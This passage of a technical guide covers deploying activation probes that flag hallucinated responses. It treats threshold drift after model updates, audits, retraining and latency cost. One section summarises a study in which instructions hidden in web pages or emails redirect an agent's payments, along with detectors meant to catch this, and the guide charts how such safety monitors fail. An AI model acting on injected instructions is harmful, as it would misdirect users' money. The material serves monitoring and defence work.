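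Kramár and colleagues measured both effects in their Gemini probes for cyberattack prompts, where a high score is suspicious. They set every threshold on short prompts and tested the probes on long ones, which they made by combining short requests with code from public repositories. The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on short ordinary prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
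|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, most suspicious running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention, weighted mean of all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, most suspicious 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The running average in the second row gives each token half the weight of the one after it. It therefore covers only a few tokens and behaves almost like a maximum, so a suspicious spot anywhere among the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long prompt can produce a high score. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more, but this alone did not prevent dilution. A probe that averaged over 10-token windows worked much better, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts worked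 about as well but cost 22 times as much.

These figures are good evidence of the direction of each error, but not of how large it would be in a hallucination probe. Few responses come close to 900,000 tokens, and the long attacks differed from the short ones in their requests as well as their length.

#### A new model or prompt

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, and fine-tuning that model (training it further on new examples) can change those activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, and personal data, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then kept the probes fixed while updating the models in twelve ways.

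Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests, depending on the method, and left it below 0.70 in about one test in seven. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for personal-data probes, compared with 8% for the most stable type. None of the four probe types detects hallucinations, so it is hard to say how fragile a hallucination probe would be. One small comparison is discouraging, because in 12 tests the AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for those that read the prompt.

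After fine-tuning, the activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan retrained the probes on the updated activations, the new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had changed the direction that separates the two classes, so the old weights no longer matched it.

The AUROC can't reveal a shift in all the scores, so it is worth checking a probe's error rates at its actual threshold after every model update, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) advises. The same check makes sense after switching to a new prompt template. Either change can move scores up or down, so the operator can't know beforehand whether to expect more misses or more false flags.

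#### Quantization

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, seems much safer for a probe than fine-tuning. Duan found an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, depending on the type of quantization, and the AUROC stayed at or above 0.70 in all 840 tests. *ProbeX*, a public repository of tools and measurements for probes on live servers, reports similar results. Four established quantization methods left its probes intact, but crude rounding to 4 bits cut the AUROC of one privacy probe by 0.23. Fine-tuning an already quantized model was the most damaging update in Duan's study.

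These results concern ranking, so an operator still has to check the threshold after quantization. The direction of any shift is again unpredictable.

Turning on prefix caching in the server can also affect a probe. The server then reuses earlier computation for text that many prompts share, so the probe can't read fresh activations for most of that text. In a *ProbeX* test with shared text, probes that read tokens inside the prompt couldn't read 94% of it. A minimum over fewer tokens can only be the same or higher, so a probe that relies on the missing tokens would miss more unreliable responses. A probe that reads only the newly written response avoids the problem.

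#### A different base rate

Longer responses alone can raise the base rate of unreliable responses. When it rises, the miss rate and false-flag rate stay the same, but the number of misses increases in proportion.

A probe that gives probabilities also becomes miscalibrated, because the same score now means a higher chance of hallucination. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, corrects this by shifting the log-odds of each prediction. For a response with probability $p$ of being hallucinated and a base rate $b$, the correction is

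$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} + \ln\frac{b_{\text{new}}/(1-b_{\text{new}})}{b_{\text{old}}/(1-b_{\text{old}})}$$

When the base rate of hallucinations goes from 10% to 20%, its odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, so the odds for every response increase by a factor of 2.25. A response with a 2.3% chance of being hallucinated under the old calibration now has a 5% chance. An operator who wants to flag everything above 5% should lower the threshold on the old score from 5% to 2.3%, which lowers the miss rate from about 9% to about 4%. Without the correction, the service lets through hallucinations worth checking. If the base rate falls and the threshold isn't corrected, the service calls the verifier more often than it should.

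### What the operator can see without labels

The share of responses flagged is the easiest thing to monitor because the service already records it. With 100,000 responses a day, chance alone rarely moves this share by more than 0.3 percentage points, so a change of several points almost certainly has another cause. Average response length and the mix of topics are also easy to track and may explain the change.

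But the flag share doesn't show what happened to the misses. The table gives five situations at the invented service, with the threshold unchanged.

| What has changed | Flag share | Share of flags that are right | Missed hallucinations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.8% | 25% | 1,000 |
| The base rate doubles to 20% | 41.8% | 43% | 2,000 |
| All scores fall by 0.18 standard deviations | 41.8% | 22% | 725 |
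| The base rate doubles and all scores rise by 0.20 standard deviations | 35.8% | 48% | 2,800 |
| A new kind of error turns 1,000 sound, unflagged responses into hallucinations that score just as high | 35.8% | 25% | 2,000 |

A doubled base rate and a small fall in scores produce the same flag share, but the doubled base rate doubles the number of misses, while the fall in scores reduces it. If the base rate and the scores both rise, the flag share may stay the same while misses nearly triple.

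The verifier's verdicts show roughly what share of the flags are right, which distinguishes a doubled base rate (43%) from a fall in scores (22%). They don't reveal the new kind of error in the last row, because the verifier never receives those responses. Its verdicts look the same as on a normal day even though the number of missed hallucinations has doubled.

### Auditing unflagged responses

Finding missed hallucinations requires labeling a random sample of the responses the probe did not flag. At the invented service, the probe leaves about 64,200 responses unflagged each day, and 1,000 of them, or 1.6%, are hallucinated. A random sample of 500 unflagged responses would therefore contain about 8 hallucinations.

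With 8 hallucinations in the audit, the 95% confidence interval for the hallucinated share of unflagged responses is 0.7% to 3.1%, or about 440 to 2,000 missed hallucinations a day. If the operator also knows that about 9,000 flagged responses a day are hallucinated, the miss rate is between 5% and 18%. This range is a little narrower than the 3% to 22% from the original calibration set, because 500 unflagged responses contain more misses than 500 random ones.

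A single audit can easily fail to reveal a serious problem. Suppose scores rise until the miss rate doubles to 20%. An audit of 500 would then contain about 13 hallucinations on average. If the operator treats 14 or more as an alarm, about 3% of audits will raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, but only about 42% will detect the doubled miss rate. Combining four audits and setting the alarm at 43 hallucinations raises the chance of detection to about 90%, so weekly audits of 500 would usually reveal such a change within a month.

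The verifier can reduce the human work. The operator could run 5,000 unflagged responses through it for 50 dollars and have a person check only those it rejects. Suppose the verifier catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly rejects 5% of sound responses. If it rejects about 310 responses and the person confirms that about 62 are hallucinations, dividing 62 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 78 hallucinations in the 5,000, or 1.6%. This takes fewer human labels than a full audit of 500 responses and finds about eight times as many hallucinations. However, the estimate depends on the assumed 80%, and hallucinations the probe misses may also be harder for the verifier to catch. A person therefore still has to label a sample of unflagged responses, including ones the verifier accepts, to measure how many hallucinations it catches.

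#### Audits that adjust the threshold automatically

Hajihashemi and Shen build random audits into their method for verifying answers. Without the audits, a threshold that passed too many wrong answers could stay too low indefinitely, because those errors would go undetected. Their method gives each audited answer more weight the less likely it was to be selected for audit.

Suppose the invented service caps misses at 10% and audits a random 1% of unflagged responses, with a verifier that is always right. With a small step size $\eta$, the update rule raises the threshold by $0.9\eta/0.01 = 90\eta$ for every miss found in the audit and lowers it by $0.1\eta$ for every flagged hallucination. At a miss rate of exactly 10%, a day brings about 10 audited misses and 9,000 flagged hallucinations, so the upward and downward steps each total about 900$\eta$ and the threshold stays where it is on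 average. If the miss rate is higher, the threshold rises.

Hajihashemi and Shen tested the method on mathematics problems that alternated between easy and hard. With a cap of 20%, it passed 11% to 14% of wrong answers, whether the difficulty changed after every problem or only after every hundred. Two systems that each used a single model for the first check also adjusted their thresholds automatically but passed between 20% and 79%, so automatic adjustment alone doesn't guarantee staying within the cap. At the invented service, one audited miss would move the threshold 900 times as far as one flagged hallucination, so the threshold could jump from day to day. Resetting it by hand every so often looks steadier.

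### Resetting the threshold

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show how much resetting a threshold can help. They studied AI agents that use software tools, for example to send emails or make payments. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email to change where a payment goes. A detector scores each field of a tool call by how strongly untrusted text influenced it, and the system allows fields that score at or below a threshold. The goal was for at most 2% of recipient and account fields to be both changed by an attacker and allowed by the system.

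Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded tool calls and added increasing random noise to the detector's scores in nine stages. With one frozen threshold for all fields, the violation rate rose from 1.7% to 5.7% and was within the 2% budget at only one stage. With a separate frozen threshold for each type of field, the rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.0%. When they instead reset those separate thresholds at each stage, using conformal risk control, it stayed between 0.1% and 0.5%.

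Most of the improvement therefore came from using separate thresholds, and the resets reduced the remaining violations. But the separate thresholds were also stricter, so some of the extra safety came from intervening more often. In a related test on unfamiliar tools, a single frozen threshold blocked or changed 9% of harmless fields, compared with 33% for fixed thresholds by field type and 42% for conformal ones.

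#### When to check, and what to do meanwhile

The operator should check the threshold before launching a fine-tuned model, a new model version or a new prompt template. Duan recommends a full check after any fine-tuning and at least a spot check after quantization. Between launches, a check is also worthwhile if the share of flagged responses moves several points outside its normal range, the audits raise an alarm, a new type of request appears or response length clearly changes.

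Rahman and colleagues suggest another trigger, the total variation distance between old and new scores. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of scores. The miss rate can rise by no more than the distance measured on hallucinated responses. For an upward shift of half a standard deviation, the distance is about 20 percentage points, so a 10% miss rate could rise to at most about 30%, though it actually rises to 22%. The bound has limited practical use because measuring the distance for hallucinated responses requires labels. In the experiment, the distance also correlated only weakly with the violation rate under frozen thresholds (0.10 and 0.19).

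While the threshold is in doubt, the safest setting is to verify every response, which adds 64,200 calls and 642 dollars a day. For a planned model update, the operator can first send 5% of traffic to the new model and verify all 5,000 of its daily responses, for 50 dollars a day. Because this includes unflagged responses, it gives a first look at the unreliable responses the probe missed.

Raising the threshold temporarily takes fewer calls, but a small rise may not be enough. If scores have drifted up by half a standard deviation, a threshold that used to miss 5% of hallucinations now misses 13%. A higher threshold that used to miss 1% now misses 3%, but it sends more than half of all responses to the verifier.

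#### Reusing old labels

After a model update, the 500 labelled responses are still useful, because each label describes a text that hasn't changed. The operator can feed the old prompts and responses through the updated model, score them again and set a provisional threshold from the new scores. This threshold is most credible after quantization, when the model's own responses should change little. A fine-tuned model may make different mistakes that don't appear in the old responses.

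The same labelled texts can show whether the probe still works at all. *ProbeX* compares the direction of the frozen probe's weights with the difference between the two classes' average activations in the quantized model. If the two directions no longer agree, the probe is measuring the wrong thing. This check identified every damaged probe in 53 tests without a false alarm, but the idea for it came from those same tests, so it may do worse on new cases.

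*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* also describes ways to reset the threshold without labels. One chooses the new threshold so that decisions on harmless inputs match those made with the old threshold before the update. This restores the false-alarm rate only if the inputs come from the same population that the old threshold was validated on. Another keeps the threshold at the same rank among the scores of unlabelled traffic. The invented service would then always flag the 35.8% of responses with the lowest scores, which would be wrong if the new model hallucinated more or less often than the old one.

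If the mix of topics is all that has changed, the operator can reweight the old labels. In the earlier example, the share of hallucinations that came on legal questions rose from a quarter to half. Each legal hallucination in the calibration set would count double, and each billing hallucination would count two thirds. The guarantees for unweighted samples no longer apply exactly. The operator also has to know the new mix of hallucinations, which can differ from the mix of requests.

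#### Fresh labels and separate thresholds

The reliable way to correct the threshold is to label a new random sample of current traffic and apply the same threshold rule to it. With another 500 responses, the new threshold would be as uncertain as the first.

Separate thresholds for different kinds of traffic can make the next reset less urgent. If billing and legal responses each had a threshold that missed 10% of their hallucinations, the overall miss rate would stay at 10% even if the mix of the two changed. Short and long responses could have separate thresholds for the same reason.

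The drawback is that each group needs its own 290 or so random labels for 95% confidence in a 10% cap, so five groups need about 1,450. If the existing 50 hallucinations were spread evenly over five groups, each group would have only 10, too few for that confidence. Conformal risk control could still guarantee a 10% average, but it would have to set each group's threshold at the highest of 10 scores, so one unusual response could determine the threshold.

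Rahman and colleagues ran into this limit with fields that contain passwords and other credentials. They had at most 22 of these per model for calibration, and sometimes none, which was far too few for the 1% cap they wanted. Combining them with other high-risk fields made the cap possible, but only for the combined group as a whole. For the invented service, it makes sense to set separate thresholds only for groups that are large and clearly score differently, and to combine the rest.

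### When to retrain the probe

Changing the threshold can't fix a probe that has become worse at ranking responses. The next table shows what a 10% miss rate requires on the bell curves as the AUROC falls.

| AUROC | False-flag rate | Verifier calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 35,800 |
| 0.85 | 43% | 47,400 |
| 0.80 | 54% | 57,300 |
| 0.70 | 71% | 72,500 |

A fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 21,500 calls a day, which cost 215 dollars. The operator should retrain if the added calls would soon cost more than retraining. With 500 labels, the measured AUROC can easily be off by 0.05 in either direction, so a drop to 0.87 is no reason to act, but a drop to 0.78 probably is.

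Rahman and colleagues report an extreme case in which the detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than chance, when attackers no longer left their exact text in the material the agent read. Resetting the thresholds brought the violation rate back under 2%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields. Meeting the cap after a reset therefore doesn't prove that a detector is still useful, so the operator also has to check the false-flag rate.

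After fine-tuning, an operator can first try a quicker repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. The method requires keeping the old model until the repair is done.

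The probe needs new training examples for a new topic. According to *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, a linear probe can be difficult to transfer directly to a new domain but is quick to adapt. McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probes by continuing their training on as few as 32 examples from the new setting, 16 from each class. At a 10% base rate, the invented service would have to label about 160 randomly chosen responses to find 16 hallucinations.

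An operator who changes models often could choose a probe that is easier to move between them. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference texts. A new model only has to process the reference texts once, without labels, before the old probe works on it. On average, probes moved this way kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, which would take an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.84. They also held up better than standard probes when a model was updated. Results varied by task, and for predicting the right answers to TruthfulQA questions, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

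Retraining, realigning or moving a probe changes its scores, so each of these repairs requires a new threshold, set on labelled responses not used in the repair.

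## How much time the probe adds to each response

The verifier checks only the flagged responses, but the probe scores all 100,000 responses a day, so any delay it causes affects every user. The probe's calculation takes almost no time. Most of the delay comes from sending the activations to the probe while the server is generating text for many users at once.

### The arithmetic

A linear probe needs two operations per activation, one multiplication and one addition. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, with its 3,584 activations, that makes 7,168 operations per token. A probe that reads every layer needs

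$$\text{operations per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{activations per layer}$$

A probe that reads all 28 layers needs about 201,000 operations. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is about 15 billion for Qwen2.5-7B itself and 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The classifier therefore does about 40,000 times as much arithmetic as the all-layer probe.

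Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained all-layer linear probes on six models to predict whether a task requires a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine. Their largest probe, for Llama-3.3-70B, reads 8,192 activations from each of 81 layers and needs about 1.3 million operations. The model's published configuration lists only 80 layers, so the extra one is evidently the embedding output, the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. The extra layer hardly changes the operation count, but a probe trained on layer 20 under one numbering convention and run on layer 20 under another reads the wrong activations.

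Reading the activations and running the probe took 0.38 milliseconds per prompt for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.69 for Llama-3.3-70B. The larger probe has eleven times as many weights but takes less than twice as long. A GPU, the processor that runs the model, should need only a few microseconds for 1.3 million operations, so fixed steps such as fetching the activations and starting the calculation must take up nearly all of the measured time. This added time is negligible when the probe runs once per response, but running it on every token at 0.4 milliseconds each would add 120 milliseconds to a 300-token response.

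### What takes time in a real server

A server first processes the whole prompt, which largely determines the time to first token, the delay before the first piece of the response arrives. It then generates the response one token at a time, and the gap between tokens is the inter-token latency. A probe can lengthen the time to first token if it reads the prompt, and can lengthen every gap between tokens if it reads the response as the server generates it.

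Generating a single token takes many small GPU operations, and having the CPU launch each one separately wastes time. Fast servers therefore record the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it for each token. This conflicts with the easiest way to read activations, a hook, which is Python code that runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that such a hook makes the GPU wait for the CPU and forces the server to run the model in a slower way. A hook on one layer can therefore slow down all the others, a delay that would be missed by timing only the probe's calculation.

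Copying the activations off the GPU also adds time. At two bytes per activation, the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B produce about 0.2 megabytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 8,192 tokens. Moving that much data to main memory takes about 66 milliseconds over a connection that carries 25 gigabytes a second. If activations are produced faster than the connection can carry them, they accumulate in GPU memory. The server needs that memory for the intermediate results of requests in progress, so it can handle fewer requests at once and eventually has to pause generation. A probe that runs on the GPU avoids nearly all of this traffic, because only its four-byte score has to be copied off.

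The server also has to track which response each activation belongs to. To use the GPU efficiently, it generates the next token for many requests in the same pass. With 32 requests in progress, a layer's output is a table with 32 rows, one for each request. When one response ends, another request takes its place, and the new prompt may add hundreds of rows at once. If the probe uses the minimum token score, the server has to keep a separate running minimum for each response. A mistake in matching rows to responses gives one user's response another user's score without causing an error message. Batching helps with the arithmetic, since one matrix multiplication can score all 32 rows.

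#### Built-in probes and general extraction tools

A probe built into the server can run on the GPU as part of normal generation. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SingProbe Technical Report*, describe such a system from the Chinese company Ant Group. They modified vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models, so that the same pipeline generates tokens and scores them. This is fast, but the operator has to carry the changes over to each new version of the server.

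General extraction tools copy whatever activations the user asks for, whether for a probe or for research. DMI-Lib, built by Yu and colleagues, replaces the Python hook with a GPU operation that CUDA graphs can include. The operation copies the chosen activations to a separate buffer on the GPU, and another process moves them to main memory while generation continues. When the connection between the GPU and main memory can't keep up, the operator can either pause generation or drop the data for some requests. If the data is dropped, a hallucination probe can't score the response, which then has to go to the verifier or reach the user unchecked.

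Reading activations can also change the generated text slightly. Compiled servers merge neighbouring operations, and a reading point between two of them forces the server to round and store a result that it would otherwise pass on directly. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, Yu and colleagues found that most reading points left the model's output identical to the last bit. These included points on the running state passed from layer to layer, which probes usually read. Two points inside the attention calculation changed the output at the 16-bit precision that servers normally use.

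### Measured overhead

The SingProbe measurements were taken under the conditions closest to those of a busy service. The probe has 5.2 million parameters, reads three layers and scores every token for signs of harmful requests, unsafe answers and hallucinations. Cui and colleagues ran it on Ling-3.0-flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, using prompts of 8,192 tokens and responses of 1,024. They kept between 1 and 32 requests in progress at once, repeated each test in eight rounds, and compared the medians with and without the probe in the same round.

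The probe raised inter-token latency by 0.2% to 0.5%. When it also read the prompt, the time to first token rose by 0.9% to 2.3%. The higher end of that range is unreliable because, with two or four simultaneous requests, the difference varied between rounds by more than its average. The inter-token overhead appears to grow with load, from 0.18% with one request to about 0.46% with 32, although Cui and colleagues conclude that overhead doesn't grow with load. Even 0.46% is tiny, but an operator with hundreds of simultaneous requests would have to test at that load.

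*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares probes that detect toxic prompts with guard models, which are separate models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The probes read the activations of every prompt token at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B. The simplest of the three combines the activations by a fixed rule, such as taking the mean. The second learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the third uses a larger attention mechanism with 35 million parameters. *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (Li and Xue, 2026) uses a hook on one layer to attach a probe for unsafe text to an 8-billion-parameter model in vLLM, and compares the probe with a guard model that reads the finished response.

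| Method and source | Language model | Load | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in probe on every response token (Cui and colleagues) | Ling-3.0-flash, 124B | 1 to 32 requests, 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | Inter-token latency +0.2% to +0.5%; no clear change in time to first token |
| The same probe, also reading the prompt (Cui and colleagues) | Ling-3.0-flash, 124B | As above | Inter-token latency +0.2% to +0.5%; time to first token +0.9% to +2.3% |
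| All-layer linear probe on the last prompt token (Sun and colleagues) | Six models, 1.7B to 70B | One score per prompt | 0.35 to 0.69 ms |
| Fixed pooling of all layers and prompt tokens (Meyoyan and Del Corro) | Llama-3.2-3B | 1 request, up to 512 tokens in, 1 out | 3.2 ms (12%) |
| Learned weights for layers and tokens (Meyoyan and Del Corro) | Llama-3.2-3B | As above | 4.5 ms (17%) |
| Attention probe with 35M parameters (Meyoyan and Del Corro) | Llama-3.2-3B | As above | 13.8 ms (52%) |
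| Separate guard model before generation, 780M to 8B parameters (Meyoyan and Del Corro) | Llama-3.2-3B | As above | 62 to 97 ms (234% to 366%) |
| General extraction with DMI-Lib (Yu and colleagues) | Models run in Hugging Face's software and vLLM | Offline batches; moderate live traffic | 0.4% to 6.8% offline; 6% on average live |
| Probe on response tokens, through a hook (Li and Xue) | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Per token | Under 1 ms |
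| Separate 8B guard model after the response (Li and Xue) | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Per response | About 480 ms |

All of these figures come from the developers, including those for the guard models they hoped to replace. The times in milliseconds also depend on the GPU, so they are harder to apply to another service than the percentages.

The reported percentages are not directly comparable. Meyoyan and Del Corro report a slowdown of 12% to 52%, compared with 0.5% for SingProbe, but their test generated only one token per request. Their probes run once, on the prompt, so if the model had written 300 tokens at 10 milliseconds each, the same probes would have made the whole response only 0.1% to 0.5% slower.

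The test also overstates the delay that guard models must add, because each guard finishes before the language model starts. An operator could avoid much of this delay by running the two at the same time, but they would still need as much memory. The language model and the largest guard together used 22.8 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 6.5 to 7.0 for the language model with a probe.

Li and Xue compare the time the probe adds per token with the time the guard model adds per response. If the probe took half a millisecond per token, it would add 480 milliseconds to a response of 960 tokens, as much as the guard model. The user would notice the probe's delay less because it would be spread over the whole response, but the server would be busy for just as much extra time.

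Suppose that a response from the invented service has 300 tokens and takes 3 seconds to generate. A linear probe that runs once, on the last token, would add about 0.4 milliseconds. Scoring every token with a built-in probe would add up to 15 milliseconds at SingProbe's rate, and a general extraction tool with a 6% overhead would add 180 milliseconds. The added time therefore depends much more on how the operator connects the probe to the server than on how many layers a linear probe reads.

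### When the score becomes available

A probe that reads the last token of the prompt produces a score before the model writes anything. Sun and colleagues use this score to steer the model by starting its response with a sentence stating whether it needs a tool. An early score can save the time spent generating a bad answer, but it ranks responses less accurately than a score that also uses the answer.

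A probe on the response tokens can score them during streaming, but each score arrives one step after its token. This is because the server computes a token's activations when it feeds that token back into the model to generate the next one. In the example, the score for a wrong year arrives about 10 milliseconds after the year itself. To keep the year from reaching the user, the service has to hold back at least one token.

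The pooling rule determines how early the service can act. With the minimum token score, the flag is final as soon as one token scores at or below the threshold, because later tokens can't raise the minimum. The service can then stop generating or call the verifier. But it can't clear a response before the last token, since the error may be in the final sentence. With the mean, a low average halfway through may rise again, so the service can't be sure whether to flag or clear the response until the end.

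Li and Xue let the operator run the probe only every few tokens. Scoring every fourth token cuts the number of probe calls by 75%, but it can miss the one digit that reveals an error. Skipping tokens also raises some minimum scores, as unreadable tokens do under prefix caching, so the operator must choose the interval before setting the threshold.

If the probe in the invented example reads the last written token of a finished response, the server needs no extra pass, because the model has already computed those activations by the time it stops generating. The server normally stops when the model generates the special marker that ends a response, and never feeds that marker back in. A probe trained on the marker's activations therefore needs one more pass through the model, which takes about 10 milliseconds in the example. Developers can easily overlook this extra pass because they usually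 feed in the complete text, including the marker, when training the probe.

If the service streams its text, scoring the finished response doesn't delay the first token, but the user may have read the whole response before the score is ready. Holding the text back until then would delay the first token by the full 3 seconds of generation, thousands of times as long as the linear probe takes to run.

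### Larger probes and LoRA adapters

Reading more layers is usually worth the time. Sun and colleagues found that a probe on all layers had an AUROC 0.024 to 0.059 higher than a probe on the middle layer, depending on the model. If reading more layers raised the invented probe's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.90, verifier calls at a 10% miss rate would fall from about 43,000 to 35,800 a day. That would save 72 dollars a day and add a fraction of a millisecond to each response.

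The benefit of adding layers levels off quickly in SingProbe. For hallucinations, the AUROC was 0.775 with one layer, 0.796 with three and 0.799 with eight. Cui and colleagues chose three because further layers take more memory and time.

Using a small neural network instead of a linear probe also adds little arithmetic. Li and Xue's network first reduces 4,096 activations to 1,024 numbers, which takes about 8.4 million operations per token. That is about a thousand times as many as for a linear probe on the same layer, but only about 0.05% of what the 8-billion-parameter model itself does. The network's F1 score was 0.941, compared with 0.892 for the linear probe. Both scores measure how well the probe reproduces a guard model's labels, including the wrong ones.

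Probes with an attention mechanism can take noticeably longer because they compare tokens with one another. During generation, such a probe stores data for each earlier token and rereads it at every step, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the response. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's test, the attention probe added more than four times as much delay as fixed pooling and used about 470 megabytes of extra GPU memory. It also had the highest F1 score on toxic prompts, 84.5% against 73.5% for fixed pooling.

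The stronger probes in Obeso and colleagues' study also use LoRA adapters, which change the language model's own calculation. An adapter adds two thin matrices alongside an existing weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, meaning that each thin matrix is 16 numbers wide, this adds about 262,000 operations to the original 33.6 million, or 0.8%. The operator can avoid all the extra operations by adding the adapter's weights to the model's before launch.

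An adapter can also change what the model writes, so an operator who wants to keep the original text has to run a second version of the model, with the adapter, over that text. One pass over the finished response is enough, and it takes much less time than writing the response did because the server can process all the tokens together. Running both versions during generation takes much longer. Cui and colleagues measured this in a system that uses a LoRA adapter to correct medical answers, not to detect errors. On a model with 100 billion parameters, running both versions raised the mean response time by 63%, from 37.3 to 60.9 seconds. They estimate that running the second version for only 64 tokens would reduce this to 39.2 seconds.

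The ordinary probe signals in the same system added an estimated 0.06 seconds, or 0.16%, to the response time. This estimate comes from timing the probe separately, at about 0.02 milliseconds per token, and adding that time to the model's response time, so it may leave out delays that occur only when the two run together.

### How to measure the overhead

These results suggest what to expect, but the operator's own server, model and traffic decide the actual figure. A test takes these steps:

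1. Take a few thousand real requests, with their real prompt lengths, and fix the length of each response so that every run generates the same number of tokens.
2. Run them with the probe off, with the server reading out activations but not scoring them, and with the complete probe. Keep the GPU, the server version and all other settings the same.
3. Send the requests at fixed rates that match normal traffic, the busiest hour and nearly full capacity.
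4. Alternate between the three setups over several rounds, and compare results within each round.
5. Record the time to first token, the inter-token latency and the total response time, each at the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles, along with throughput and peak GPU memory.

The run without scoring shows how much of the added time comes from reading out the activations and how much from the probe's calculation. If this run is almost as slow as the one with the complete probe, a smaller probe will save little time, and the operator should look for a faster way to read the activations. The baseline run, with the probe off, has to use the server's fastest normal settings. If the probe works only with CUDA graphs turned off, turning them off in the baseline too would hide the slowdown from losing them, which may be the largest part of the time the probe adds.

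Median inter-token latency can stay the same even if the probe causes occasional pauses. Suppose the probe makes the server pause for 50 milliseconds at one token in every hundred and has no effect on the others. The median doesn't change, but a 300-token response contains three pauses on average, which add 150 milliseconds, and 95% of responses of that length contain at least one. Cui and colleagues report only medians, so their results don't rule out pauses of this kind.

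Measuring the slowest cases takes many requests. In a run of 1,000, only about ten requests are slower than the true 99th percentile, and by chance that percentile can fall anywhere from the 4th to the 17th slowest. Cui and colleagues sent 24 to 96 requests per round, so the 99th percentile of the time to first token would be roughly the slowest request's time.

The fixed sending rate matters because requests then queue up if the server slows down. Cui and colleagues instead kept a fixed number of requests in progress, so a slower server would have received new requests less often. Real users send requests without waiting for other users' requests to finish. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server busy 90% of the time, making each job 5% longer nearly doubles the average time from arrival to completion. The effect should be smaller on a language model server, which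 handles many requests together, but the same small overhead can still cause much longer delays near full capacity than on a quiet server.

The hypothetical service receives 1.2 requests a second on average. At 3 seconds each, about 3.5 are in progress at a time, and perhaps 10 to 15 in the busiest hour, so a test with one request at a time would be a poor measure of the delay the probe adds. The probe's effect on throughput determines how much extra hardware it requires. If the probe cuts the number of responses that a fully loaded server can complete by 6%, the operator needs about 6% more GPUs for the same peak traffic.

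To check the scores, the operator should feed the responses generated in these same runs through the software that scored the calibration set and compare the results with the live server's scores. Different layer numbering, a skipped token or a mix-up between requests would make the two sets of scores differ.

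## How much overhead is acceptable

No single limit on percentage overhead suits every service. Half a second of overhead is 17% of a 3-second response but less than 2% of a 30-second one, and nobody notices it in a report that a program writes overnight. It makes more sense to decide how many seconds the service can spare and then see which thresholds stay within that limit.

### From a delay budget to a threshold

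Suppose the service holds back each finished response until the probe has scored it and, if the probe flags it, until the verifier has checked it. Then

$$\text{mean added delay} = \text{probe time} + \text{flag share} \times \text{verifier time}$$

With a 1-millisecond probe and the threshold that misses 10% of hallucinations, the mean delay is 0.001 + 0.358 × 1.5, or about 0.54 seconds. That is 18% of the assumed 3-second response time, and 7% of an 8-second one. The verifier accounts for all but 1 millisecond of the delay, so the threshold matters far more than the probe's speed. Raising the miss rate to 20% cuts the mean delay to 0.34 seconds, and lowering it to 5% increases the delay to 0.73 seconds, while a probe ten times slower would add only 9 milliseconds.

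An operator who starts from a delay budget can turn the formula round:

$$\text{flag share} \le \frac{\text{delay budget} - \text{probe time}}{\text{verifier time}}$$

With a budget of 0.3 seconds, the invented service can flag 20% of its responses and misses about 2,400 hallucinations a day. If a general extraction tool adds 180 milliseconds to each response, only 0.12 seconds remain for the verifier. The service can then flag only 8% of responses and misses about 5,000 hallucinations a day, so a slow connection to the probe matters when the budget is tight.

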